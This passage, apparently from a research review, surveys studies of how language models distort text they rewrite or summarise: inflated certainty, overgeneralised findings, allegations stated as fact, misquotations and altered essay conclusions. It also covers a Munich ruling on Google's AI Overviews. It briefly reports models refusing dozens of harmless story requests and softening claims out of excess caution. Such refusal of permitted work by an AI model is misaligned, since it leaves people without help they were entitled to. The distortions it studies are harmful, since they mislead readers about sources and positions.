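People sometimes ask a model to rewrite text that a model has already rewritten, for example when they shorten a summary and then turn it into an email. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. The judge compared each paraphrase with the original sentence.

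Most of the distortion in science findings appeared in the first round and changed little afterwards, but inflation in radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of inflated sentences grew by 13 to 20 percentage points after the first round, while deflation stayed roughly level. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and later "are present".

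The rise from 20% to 40% is much smaller than it would be if each of the five rounds independently gave every sentence a 20% chance of inflation and no later round undid it. In that case, a sentence would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting through all five rounds without inflation, so about 67% of sentences would end up inflated.

This gap shows that the simple picture is wrong, but not that the model became more careful in later rounds. A more likely explanation is that sentences differ in how easily a model can inflate them. Half of the sample came from a pool of sentences that sounded certain, and "The right lung is clear" leaves little room for more certainty. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model can inflate only half of the sentences, and that each of these has a 40% chance of inflation in every round. One round would then inflate 20% of the whole sample, as observed,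 and five rounds would inflate

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%.

That is close to the observed 40%, even though the model in this example behaves identically in every round.

Belem and colleagues followed individual radiology sentences and found that those that had become more certain than the original rarely changed back in later rounds, so such reversals could have lowered the total only slightly.

The gap also doesn't measure how much more overstated each claim becomes. The rate counts an inflated sentence once, however inflated it is, so a sentence that is slightly too confident after one round and badly wrong after five adds the same amount to both rates. Someone who needs several versions of a text would be safer making each one from the original.

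### Whole documents

Most people give a model more than one sentence at a time. Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase 500 abstracts of papers from 2020 or summarise them in a sentence, and paraphrase or simplify the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. For abstracts, the judge found the claims shared by the original and the rewrite, then compared how certain each claim sounded in the two texts. For radiology reports, it compared sentences.

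The models changed the certainty of 15.0–24.8% of the claims in abstracts and 2.0–5.0% of the sentences in reports. In abstracts, they inflated the certainty of 3.1 to 11.3 times as many claims as they deflated, a much stronger tendency towards inflation than in single sentences. In reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but they apply to each claim, and a document contains many. If a model changes the certainty of 22.8% of claims, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with abstracts, a rewrite that keeps five findings will on average distort about one of them. Radiology reports in the single-sentence sample had about six sentences each, so Claude's rate of 3.4% per sentence would mean roughly one altered sentence for every five reports. The researchers had not checked this version of the judge against human ratings, and they describe the document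 results as initial evidence.

### Broader claims

A summary can also exaggerate a study by applying its result to more people or situations than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for three kinds of broad conclusion. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

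- **Generic claims** describe a whole category without saying how many of its members they apply to. "Parental warmth is protective" is generic, whereas a sentence about the families in a study is not.
- **Present-tense claims** turn what happened in a study into something that holds now. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek's summary said that it "is associated" with it.
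- **Recommendations** turn a finding into advice. For example, "OCD patients benefit from CBT" could become "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients."

Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralization when a summary contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds and the original did not. They did not assess whether the broader claim was true or justified.

Of the four parts of a claim, broadening a claim changes the proposition, while certainty inflation changes the firmness. If a model rewrote the incident note as "Priya Shah's team suspects that releases exhaust the database connections", the team would sound no surer than before, but their suspicion about one release would have become a suspicion about releases in general.

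A summary can make a claim broader but less certain. One abstract reported that, among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary's claim is broader because it omits osteoarthritis and the 90 days and switches from past to present tense. But "suggests" is weaker than "resulted in". Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may", so their rates don't measure how often models make claims sound more certain.

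The models differed greatly. Each model summarized 100 medical abstracts in response to a simple request. The next table shows how many of the abstracts, and how many of each model's summaries, contained at least one broad conclusion.

| Text | Texts with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
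| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weak reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.064). A low rate of overgeneralization also doesn't guarantee that a model preserves the source's level of certainty, since the later Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted the certainty of 74.8% of news rewrites in the test by Belem and colleagues.

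Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

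The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that models wrote broad conclusions 4.85 times as often as experts. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.08, which corresponds to 68% of the model summaries. In this made-up case, the models would overgeneralize a little over twice as often as the experts.

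The comparison also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts had stayed closest to the originals, so the odds ratio might have been smaller with a wider range of models. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, which is a demanding standard, and a university press office might have done worse.

### Exaggeration by people

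University press offices have exaggerated research findings a good deal. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the research papers behind them. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's in studies that had found only correlations, and conclusions about humans that went beyond the paper's in studies of animals, cells or simulations.

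| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of this exaggeration was already in the universities' press releases, though journalists often get the blame for it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Exaggerated releases did not attract significantly more coverage, so exaggerating didn't clearly help the universities. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that overstated causal claims later became less common in press releases.

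The 33% for causal claims isn't directly comparable to the models' rates of inflation because the two measure different things. Sumner and colleagues used a scale that ranks "might increase cancer risk" below "increases cancer risk", which is a difference in certainty. But the scale also ranks "is associated with" below both, and replacing an association with a cause changes what is being claimed. Their other two categories are closer to the overgeneralizations that Peters and Chin-Yee counted.

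For a closer comparison, Belem and colleagues used news versions of the 397 science findings that journalists had already written. The same judge rated 23.9% of these as differing in certainty from the original. For the five models' news rewrites, the figure ranged from 44.3% to 75.3%, so even the lowest rate was almost twice the journalists' rate.

The researchers point out that this was not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole articles for real readers, had context that the models lacked, and had not been asked to restate a particular sentence. The selection of sentences may also have favoured the journalists. The researchers used only findings whose news version human raters had scored as a close match in content, and a badly exaggerated version would probably have scored lower. The models' rewrites were not filtered this way. The figures therefore show only that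 these models did worse than a selection of published news sentences. To find out whether they do worse than people at the same task, someone would need to give both the same sentences and instructions.

### Signs in published writing

If researchers use models to polish their writing, published papers might contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use, offers some evidence of this. In the later abstracts, the frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed almost level. The paper argues that a change in the field's norms would also have made assertive words more common, so the pattern fits models removing hedges.

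That argument isn't conclusive, because authors who compete for places at conferences could drop hedges without adding any assertive words. Word counts also can't show that a particular claim became more certain than its author intended. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection in Japanese YouTube Videos*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarise the transcripts of 74 long medical videos. Tentative words became rarer in the summaries, but so did words that express certainty. Anyone who had counted only the tentative words would have concluded that the summaries were more assertive.

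### Models released since mid-2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often models released since the middle of the year make claims sound more certain than their sources. Belem and colleagues ran their tests between March and May. Park and colleagues published their study of retold news in October, but they used earlier models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5).

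*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing newer models. In September and October 2026, the researchers gave paragraphs from computer science papers to 12 models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A model judge then labelled what happened to each claim, and "strengthened" was one of the possible labels. But the study is about excessive caution, and its main results concern claims that the models softened or retracted. In one experiment, models asked only to polish a paragraph softened 3–11% of the claims. Most of the rest were kept or strengthened, but the published rates do not separate the two.

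Newer GPT models may therefore be more prone to deflating claims than to inflating them. The full GPT-5.4 deflated scientific findings twice as often as it inflated them when writing for a newspaper, and Liao and colleagues found that later GPT versions softened more claims than earlier ones when revising for peer review. However, asking a model to satisfy reviewers invites caution, unlike asking it for a news story. Testing the newer models on Belem and colleagues' tasks would show whether they also inflate less in ordinary rewriting.

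## How often do models lose track of who made a claim?

A rewrite can keep a claim as firm as it was in the source and still mislead readers about whose claim it is. Estimates of how often models do this vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Park and colleagues had models summarize news articles and counted claims that the article attributed to someone but the summary stated as fact. On average, their judges found at least one such claim in 44.9% of summaries. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found significant confusion of opinion with fact in 6% of AI assistants' answers to news questions.

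### Six distortions in retold news

Park and colleagues started with 2,000 English-language articles from 2014 to 2026, covering seven regions of the world and four levels of severity, from trade and sport to massacres. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each summarised every article at roughly half its length. For each article, the researchers also asked one of the three models to retell it as a story of about 200 words, in the voice of one of twelve narrators. The models declined 74 of these requests (Claude declined 72), which left 1,926 stories. The researchers compared each story with the same model's summary of the same article.

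The two models that had not written a text then judged it. For each of six kinds of distortion, a judge decided whether it occurred, quoted the passages that showed it, and decided whether the narrator's point of view warranted it. For example, a victim telling the story may leave out what they could not have known, but no narrator may leave out who committed a harmful act. A summary has no narrator, so every distortion in one counted as unwarranted. The table gives the share of texts with an unwarranted distortion, averaged over the judges.

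| Distortion | What the retelling does | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | States an attributed claim as plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective omission | Drops important content that the length left room for | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | Adds facts or evaluations that the article lacks | 41.7% | 54.6% |
| Causal fading | Turns a stated cause into mere sequence or coincidence | 2.4% | 16.9% |
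| Vanishing actor | Leaves out who committed a harmful act | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Role reversal | Swaps or confuses perpetrator and victim | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Lost attribution was the most common distortion in summaries, where the models were supposed to stay close to the article. Almost half of the summaries had lost an attribution, though not all of them necessarily misled readers seriously. The judges' instructions didn't require a claim to be disputed for its lost attribution to count. Changing "Officials said the bridge will reopen on Monday" to "The bridge will reopen on Monday" would count, just as stating a disputed accusation as fact would. The rate is also per text, so a 300-word text counts even if it drops only one "police said".

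The judges also differed greatly in strictness. The standard deviation across the three judges was 24.5 percentage points for lost attribution in summaries and 13.8 points in stories. For the three most common distortions combined, pairs of judges disagreed in more than a third of cases. Park and colleagues therefore claim only that these distortions are common in both kinds of text, and the 44.9% is best read the same way.

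The lower rate in stories is not good evidence that models attribute claims more carefully when they tell stories. The judges excused about a third of all the distortions they found in stories, because the narrator's point of view explained them, but they could excuse none in summaries. If they excused a third of the lost attributions too, the rate in stories before any excuses would have been

34.0% ÷ (2/3) = 51%,

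which is higher than the rate in summaries. The true figure could be quite different, because the excused share varied from under 4% for faded causes to over half for omissions. The stories were also shorter than the summaries, at 194 words on average against 304, and a claim that a story leaves out can't lose its attribution.

The researchers also counted attribution phrases with a program that uses grammar and fixed patterns instead of a model's judgment. There were 0.65 per hundred words in summaries and 0.28 in stories. At the average lengths, that is about two phrases per summary and one for every two stories. So a typical story gave readers little or no indication of who had claimed what, even though the judges objected to the stories less often. The count can't distinguish a model that deleted "police said" from one that deleted the whole claim.

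### Causes and culprits

Causal wording was also less common in stories, with 0.05 phrases per hundred words compared with 0.12 in summaries. The judges found that causes had become less clear seven times as often in stories as in summaries, and that whoever was responsible had been left out about six times as often. The judges agreed with each other less often than these averages might suggest. Two judges agreed that the text distorted who did what, or what caused what, in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries.

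Where these distortions clearly raised or lowered the perpetrator's responsibility, they lowered it in 67.4% of cases. Stories told by a "neutral observer" were the most lenient, reducing the perpetrator's responsibility in 35 of 42 cases and increasing it in two. Stories told by the perpetrator reduced it in 165 of 239. Only stories told by bereaved relatives clearly leaned the other way, with 44 increases and 30 reductions. Those told by investigators were almost evenly split, with 11 increases and 10 reductions. Each article had a single narrator, so some of these differences may come from the articles, but a user who asks for a neutral retelling of a crime can't rely on it to assign blame neutrally.

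Checking a story for false statements misses many such changes, as the earlier figure of 34.0% for contradiction-free stories shows. (The rate of lost attribution in stories is the same only by coincidence.) The earlier figure left out neutral subjects such as diplomacy and sport. Of the 481 stories about these, 209 contained no contradiction, and judges found a distortion of this kind in 24.9% of those, though two judges agreed in only three stories. Looking for passive verbs, which writers often use to avoid naming a culprit, would not help either, because passives made up 13.5% of the verbs in the articles and only 6.5% in the stories.

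The judges disagreed most in cases involving the perpetrator's responsibility. Pairs of judges gave different verdicts in 65.9% of those cases, compared with 2.7% of other judgments about who did what and why. The method may explain part of this gap. A judge recorded whom a distortion affected only after detecting one, so the comparison group probably includes the many texts in which neither judge found anything.

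The paper's three authors then labelled 50 of the disputed cases themselves, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| What the judges disagreed about | Cases | Authors unanimous | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a distortion occurred | 32 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Whether the narrator warranted it | 18 | 2 | −0.07 |

The last column gives Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the 18 cases about warrant, one author excused 15 distortions and condemned none, while another excused two and condemned 12. Park and colleagues conclude that people converge on whether a distortion occurred but not on whether it was justified. "Converge" overstates a κ of 0.38, although these cases were deliberately hard. Whether a distortion was justified is mostly not a question for an ordinary rewrite, such as the incident note for customers, because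 there is no invented narrator whose point of view could excuse a missing name.

### Opinions that become general statements

A model that draws on many documents has more names to keep track of. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on a task that resembles a reporter's research. They collected 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then asked five questions of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for specific testimony and data from court cases. The tools received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, though ChatGPT could take no more than 100. This gave 40 responses, which one author checked sentence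 by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added baseless descriptions of the documents, such as that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners", or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns that a news article had quoted from a source became the model's own assertions. Sometimes a model kept some caution by writing "is seen as" but did not specify who saw it that way. All three tools made errors of this kind.

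The 30% covers every kind of unsupported statement, so it is not a rate of lost attribution. It is also imprecise, because even if the 40 responses were a random sample, 12 faulty ones would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Only one person marked the errors, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have flagged the same sentences. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional. The study's examples are more useful, because they show that a model can lose an attribution even when no one has asked it for a story or a change of style.

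### What someone said and what happened

Every statement in a conversation has a speaker, so a summary can lose an attribution in almost any sentence. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call it "viewpoint distortion" when a summary presents something a speaker said as fact. In one of their examples, an assistant tells a user that it is looking up a recipe. A summary that reads "The assistant began looking up a recipe" makes this error, because the summariser knows only that the assistant said so.

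The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to write faithful, concise summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. Of the 192 summaries, 20.8% contained a viewpoint distortion. The distortion usually came near the start, because people often open a conversation by explaining why they want something, and the summary repeats their explanation as fact.

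Whether this is an error depends on the use. Ramnath and colleagues call it subjective and leave it out of their total for hallucinations. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in a conversation between, say, a bank and its customer. Losing the attribution hardly matters for the recipe. But if a customer tells the bank, "I never authorised this payment," the summary "The customer did not authorise the payment" states as fact what the bank has to investigate, while "The customer says they did not authorise the payment" leaves the question open.

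The 20.8% comes from one model and conversations with only two speakers, labeled "Human" and "Assistant". Meetings with several named people could give a different rate. Other models may also be poor at catching the error. When Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to detect it, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 78% on whole summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

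Crediting a view to the wrong speaker seems to be much rarer than presenting it as fact, at least when there are few speakers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Are They Talking About?*, had 12 models summarise 100 discussions in which two people exchanged opinions about a news article. For each opinion that a summary failed to convey, another model identified the reason. Attribution to the wrong person accounted for less than 3% of these failures in every model. The highest share, 2.86%, belonged to GPT-4o, which failed to convey about 24% of the opinions, so it misattributed only about

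0.24 × 0.0286 ≈ 0.7%

of all the opinions in the discussions. Most failures had a different cause: the model left a reference such as "him" or "this team" unclear, or resolved it wrongly. This is reassuring only up to a point. The models had been told to summarise each participant's opinions, which kept their attention on the speakers, and a news report may quote a dozen people instead of two.

### Sources, quotes and opinions in answers about the news

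The EBU study used real news and far more human raters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and the broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers. The assistants had to find their sources as well as report them accurately, so the results are only indirect evidence about how they rewrite a text they are given.

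The journalists rated sourcing, direct quotes and the separation of opinion from fact separately.

| What the journalists checked | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest rate among the broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing: does the cited source support the claim? | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Direct quotes: are the words and the speaker right? | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotes | 2% and 25% |
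| Opinion and fact: is it clear what is opinion, and whose? | 6% | 1% and 17% |

The sourcing figure is the least relevant to rewrites because it includes answers with no links or with links to irrelevant pages. Gemini also raised the figure, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. The measure of opinion and fact is the closest to attribution loss.

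In one example, Copilot's answer to Czech Radio presented a politician's opinion as fact. The claim that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history" came from an interview with Alexandr Vondra. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot's answer repeated the White House's explanation without attributing it or mentioning that several economists had rejected it.

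The 6% is much lower than the rate Park and colleagues found in summaries, but the two figures don't conflict. The journalists counted only significant issues, and some of the questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, left little room for opinions. The rate may also be falling. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues of this kind fell from 12% for answers generated in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025, although the method changed slightly in between. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a readership research organisation in Poland repeated the study and presented similar overall results in January 2026.

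Some answers did name a source for an opinion but got a nested attribution wrong, naming the news outlet instead of the person it had quoted. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" argued that Orbán had undermined democratic institutions. The Swedish broadcaster SVT objected that it had not criticised him. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Readers have no reason to suspect these mistakes, because the sentences look properly attributed.

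Errors in quotes can be just as hard to see. ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it. Perplexity named the right speaker but changed her words. A British union leader had said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", and Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". That would be close to acceptable as a paraphrase, but it is false inside quotation marks, where readers expect her exact words.

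The New York Times made this kind of error when it published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative politician, as a quotation from him. A summary uses new wording, so it can describe someone's views accurately and still be false as a quotation. Even an editor who knows those views well could miss the error. To catch it, someone has to look for the exact words in a recording, a transcript or the politician's own writing.

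### Allegations restated as fact

Losing an attribution can also change what a publisher has to defend in court. The sentence "A former customer alleges that the shop runs a scam" is accurate as long as the customer alleges it. If a rewriter deletes the first five words, the publisher is making the accusation itself, and the sentence is accurate only if the shop does run a scam.

A German court ruled in 2026 on accusations that an AI system had made in its own words. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. One overview began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and none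 of the linked pages tied the publishers to scams or subscription traps.

In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026) held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly liable for what appears in their results. According to The Decoder, this was because a search engine merely makes other people's content findable. The Munich court decided that AI Overviews are different because they are Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines and hosting services. It granted an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

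The accusation in the Munich case had no source at all, so the ruling does not settle what happens when a model removes the attribution from an allegation that somebody really made. Much of the court's reasoning still seems to apply, though. The court stressed that the system presented its results "in its own words and according to its own structure", which is also true of most rewrites. A company that publishes an unattributed allegation in that form would find it hard to argue that it was only passing on what others had said.

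Keeping the attribution doesn't guarantee protection from liability. The order in LG München I forbids Google from either asserting or spreading the claims about the publishers. The judgment's headnotes also extend liability to unlawful expressions of opinion, so relabelling an accusation as an opinion would not necessarily help. Attribution does tell readers that a claim is an allegation and who made it.

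Google argued that people could follow the links and verify the information themselves, but the court rejected this argument. Readers who see a link next to an unhedged accusation know where to check it, but have no reason to think they need to. Google said in June it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

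## Do models weaken or shift the author's own position?

Most claims in the last section belonged to someone other than the writer. The final sentence of the incident note, "I am convinced we should stop Friday releases", is the author's own view, and a rewrite can change that too. Recent studies show that models often alter what an author argues, though not always towards caution. On contested political topics, models tend to push texts towards the same side, whichever side the author took.

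### Three kinds of change

| Change | Rewrite of the author's view on Friday releases |
|---|---|
| A firm view becomes tentative | It might be worth stopping Friday releases. |
| A view becomes neutral | There are good arguments for and against Friday releases. |
| A view moves towards the other side, or becomes stronger | Friday releases can continue if we test them better. / We must never release on a Friday again. |

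The tentative version is an example of certainty deflation, which Belem and colleagues measured for factual claims. Unlike the neutral version, it still shows which way the author leans.

In the last row, the rewrite changes the position itself, and the new position may sound as certain as the old one. "Friday releases can continue if we test them better" contains no hedge, so someone who checks only whether the rewrite sounds as certain as the original could easily approve it.

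### Essays written with a chatbot

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as much as they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, producing less than 40% of their text with it, and 27 used it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

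The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than in the group without a model. An increase of that size would raise the share from 20% to about 34%, or from 40% to about 68%. The paper's introduction describes the result as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance", which a reader could easily mistake for 70% of essays changing sides.

The study looked at co-writing rather than rewriting. Many heavy users asked the model for ideas or whole paragraphs, so there was often no source text with a position to preserve. Participants also chose how much to use the model. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have relied on it more, in which case some of their essays would have been neutral without it.

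Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey what the users thought. But their questionnaires covered attitudes to AI and writing, not money, so they had no record of the users' opinions about money to compare with the essays. In one neutral essay that they print, the user had asked for the balanced thesis, telling the model to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness.

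The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the results.

### Edits to 86 student essays

The second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues is closer to ordinary rewriting. It used 86 essays on self-driving cars from ArgRewrite V.2, a collection that other researchers gathered from university students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to compare each model's revision with the student's.

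The models received five instructions: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, an expansion, and the completion of an essay from its opening. They replaced far more of the students' vocabulary than the students did themselves. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions and by 31–56% in minimal edits, while the students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Some of the lost pronouns would have been the "I" in phrases like "I believe", which tells readers that a claim is the author's opinion.

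The prompt for the "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which a model could take as a request to replace every sentence. The grammar prompt asked only for a revision "for grammar", but in the main experiment the model also received the expert's comments, some of which were about claims, evidence and reasoning. A model that changed the argument may have been following those comments.

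### Changed conclusions

One student concluded that self-driving cars would do more harm than good. The student left that sentence unchanged when revising, but GPT-5 mini changed it under each of these three instructions.

| Version | Conclusion about self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Student's draft and revision | They "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| GPT-5 mini, grammar edit | They are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" |
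| GPT-5 mini, minimal edit | They "present serious trade-offs" and "offer real benefits for certain groups" |
| GPT-5 mini, general revision | They "hold some promise", but their risks and costs "outweigh the advantages" |

The grammar edit made a firm view tentative and limited it to the near future. The minimal edit made the view more neutral, though it still recommended improving human-driven cars instead of rushing to replace them. The general revision gave the model the most freedom but kept the student's side of the argument most clearly, so asking for a lighter edit doesn't guarantee a more faithful conclusion.

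In another essay, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite. It also deleted "perhaps", so the student seemed surer of the second claim, even though the first no longer supported it.

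People also change their positions when they revise. A third student's draft weighed the benefits and dangers of self-driving cars, then said the writer was "wary" of them and would not buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the student took a firmer position, writing, "I believe that we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". Given the same draft and comments, GPT-5 mini kept the wariness but added, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". The student's change is legitimate because authors may change their minds, but the model attributed to the student a view that the draft did not express and the student's own revision went against.

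Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the conclusions of essays, but they support this with examples rather than a count. The examples show that the error happens even when someone asks only for better grammar, but they don't show how common it is.

### What distance between embeddings shows

The paper's main measure of changed meaning is the distance between text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. Abdulhai and colleagues computed one for each draft and each revision, reduced the lists to two dimensions, and drew an arrow from draft to revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and pointed mostly the same way, into an area of the plot that contained no student essays.

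This is good evidence that the models made large changes that resembled each other, but it doesn't show that they changed what the essays argued. Formal vocabulary, fewer anecdotes and a different structure can all move an embedding, even if the author's position stays the same. A small edit can also reverse a position. "We should stop Friday releases" and "We should not stop Friday releases" have the same subject and differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close together. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions discards more information, and neither dimension measures whether an essay is for or against self-driving cars.

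The distances are more useful for comparing instructions. With one embedding model, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by an average of 0.042 with the expert's comments and 0.013 without them. With another, its grammar edits without comments shifted the essays by 0.051, compared with 0.240 for its "minimal" edits. A plain request to correct grammar therefore seems much safer than the headline result suggests.

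Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, used some of the same student essays but reached a very different conclusion, that rewriting did not change the meaning of the texts. They asked models to improve essays and short argumentative texts, then measured the results with 57 metrics. They analyzed a version of Llama 3.1 70B most closely. The models merged sentences and shortened most texts, and the rewrites generally scored higher for coherence and persuasiveness.

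But none of their metrics directly measured which side a text took. They considered that a bias towards positive language might turn an argument against something into one in favour of it, so they measured sentiment and found that Llama's rewrites moved slightly towards a neutral tone. A text's tone is separate from its position, though. "Self-driving cars would prevent thousands of horrible deaths" uses grim words to support the technology, and a rewriter could calm the language without changing the argument.

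Another of their measures is closer to this question. A classifier labelled sentences as major claims, which state an author's main point, or as supporting claims, premises or none of these. In the self-driving essays, Llama's rewrites contained 0.4 to 0.5 fewer major claims on average than the originals. Some authors' main points may have become harder to find, or the drop may be a side effect of merging sentences. In another set of student essays, the number rose by 0.26. The classifier was right only 77% of the time, so these results are weak evidence at best.

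### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured position more directly. They tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and feminism. The models edited posts from Twitter to improve them, or turned one-sentence arguments into posts. The system prompt, which sets a model's general rules, included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". One of the three prompts for improving posts was for a "more engaging" version, which may have encouraged stronger wording. The other two were only for improvement or polish.

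The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They averaged the embeddings of texts that people had already labelled as for a topic, did the same for those labelled as against it, and based the score on which average a new text was closer to. Embeddings are more informative about position here than they were for the student essays, because each text is compared with texts whose positions are known. The classifier combined the results of five embedding models and agreed with the human labels for 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments.

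If *x* is the score of the original and *y* the score of the rewrite, the change is

β = *y* − *x*.

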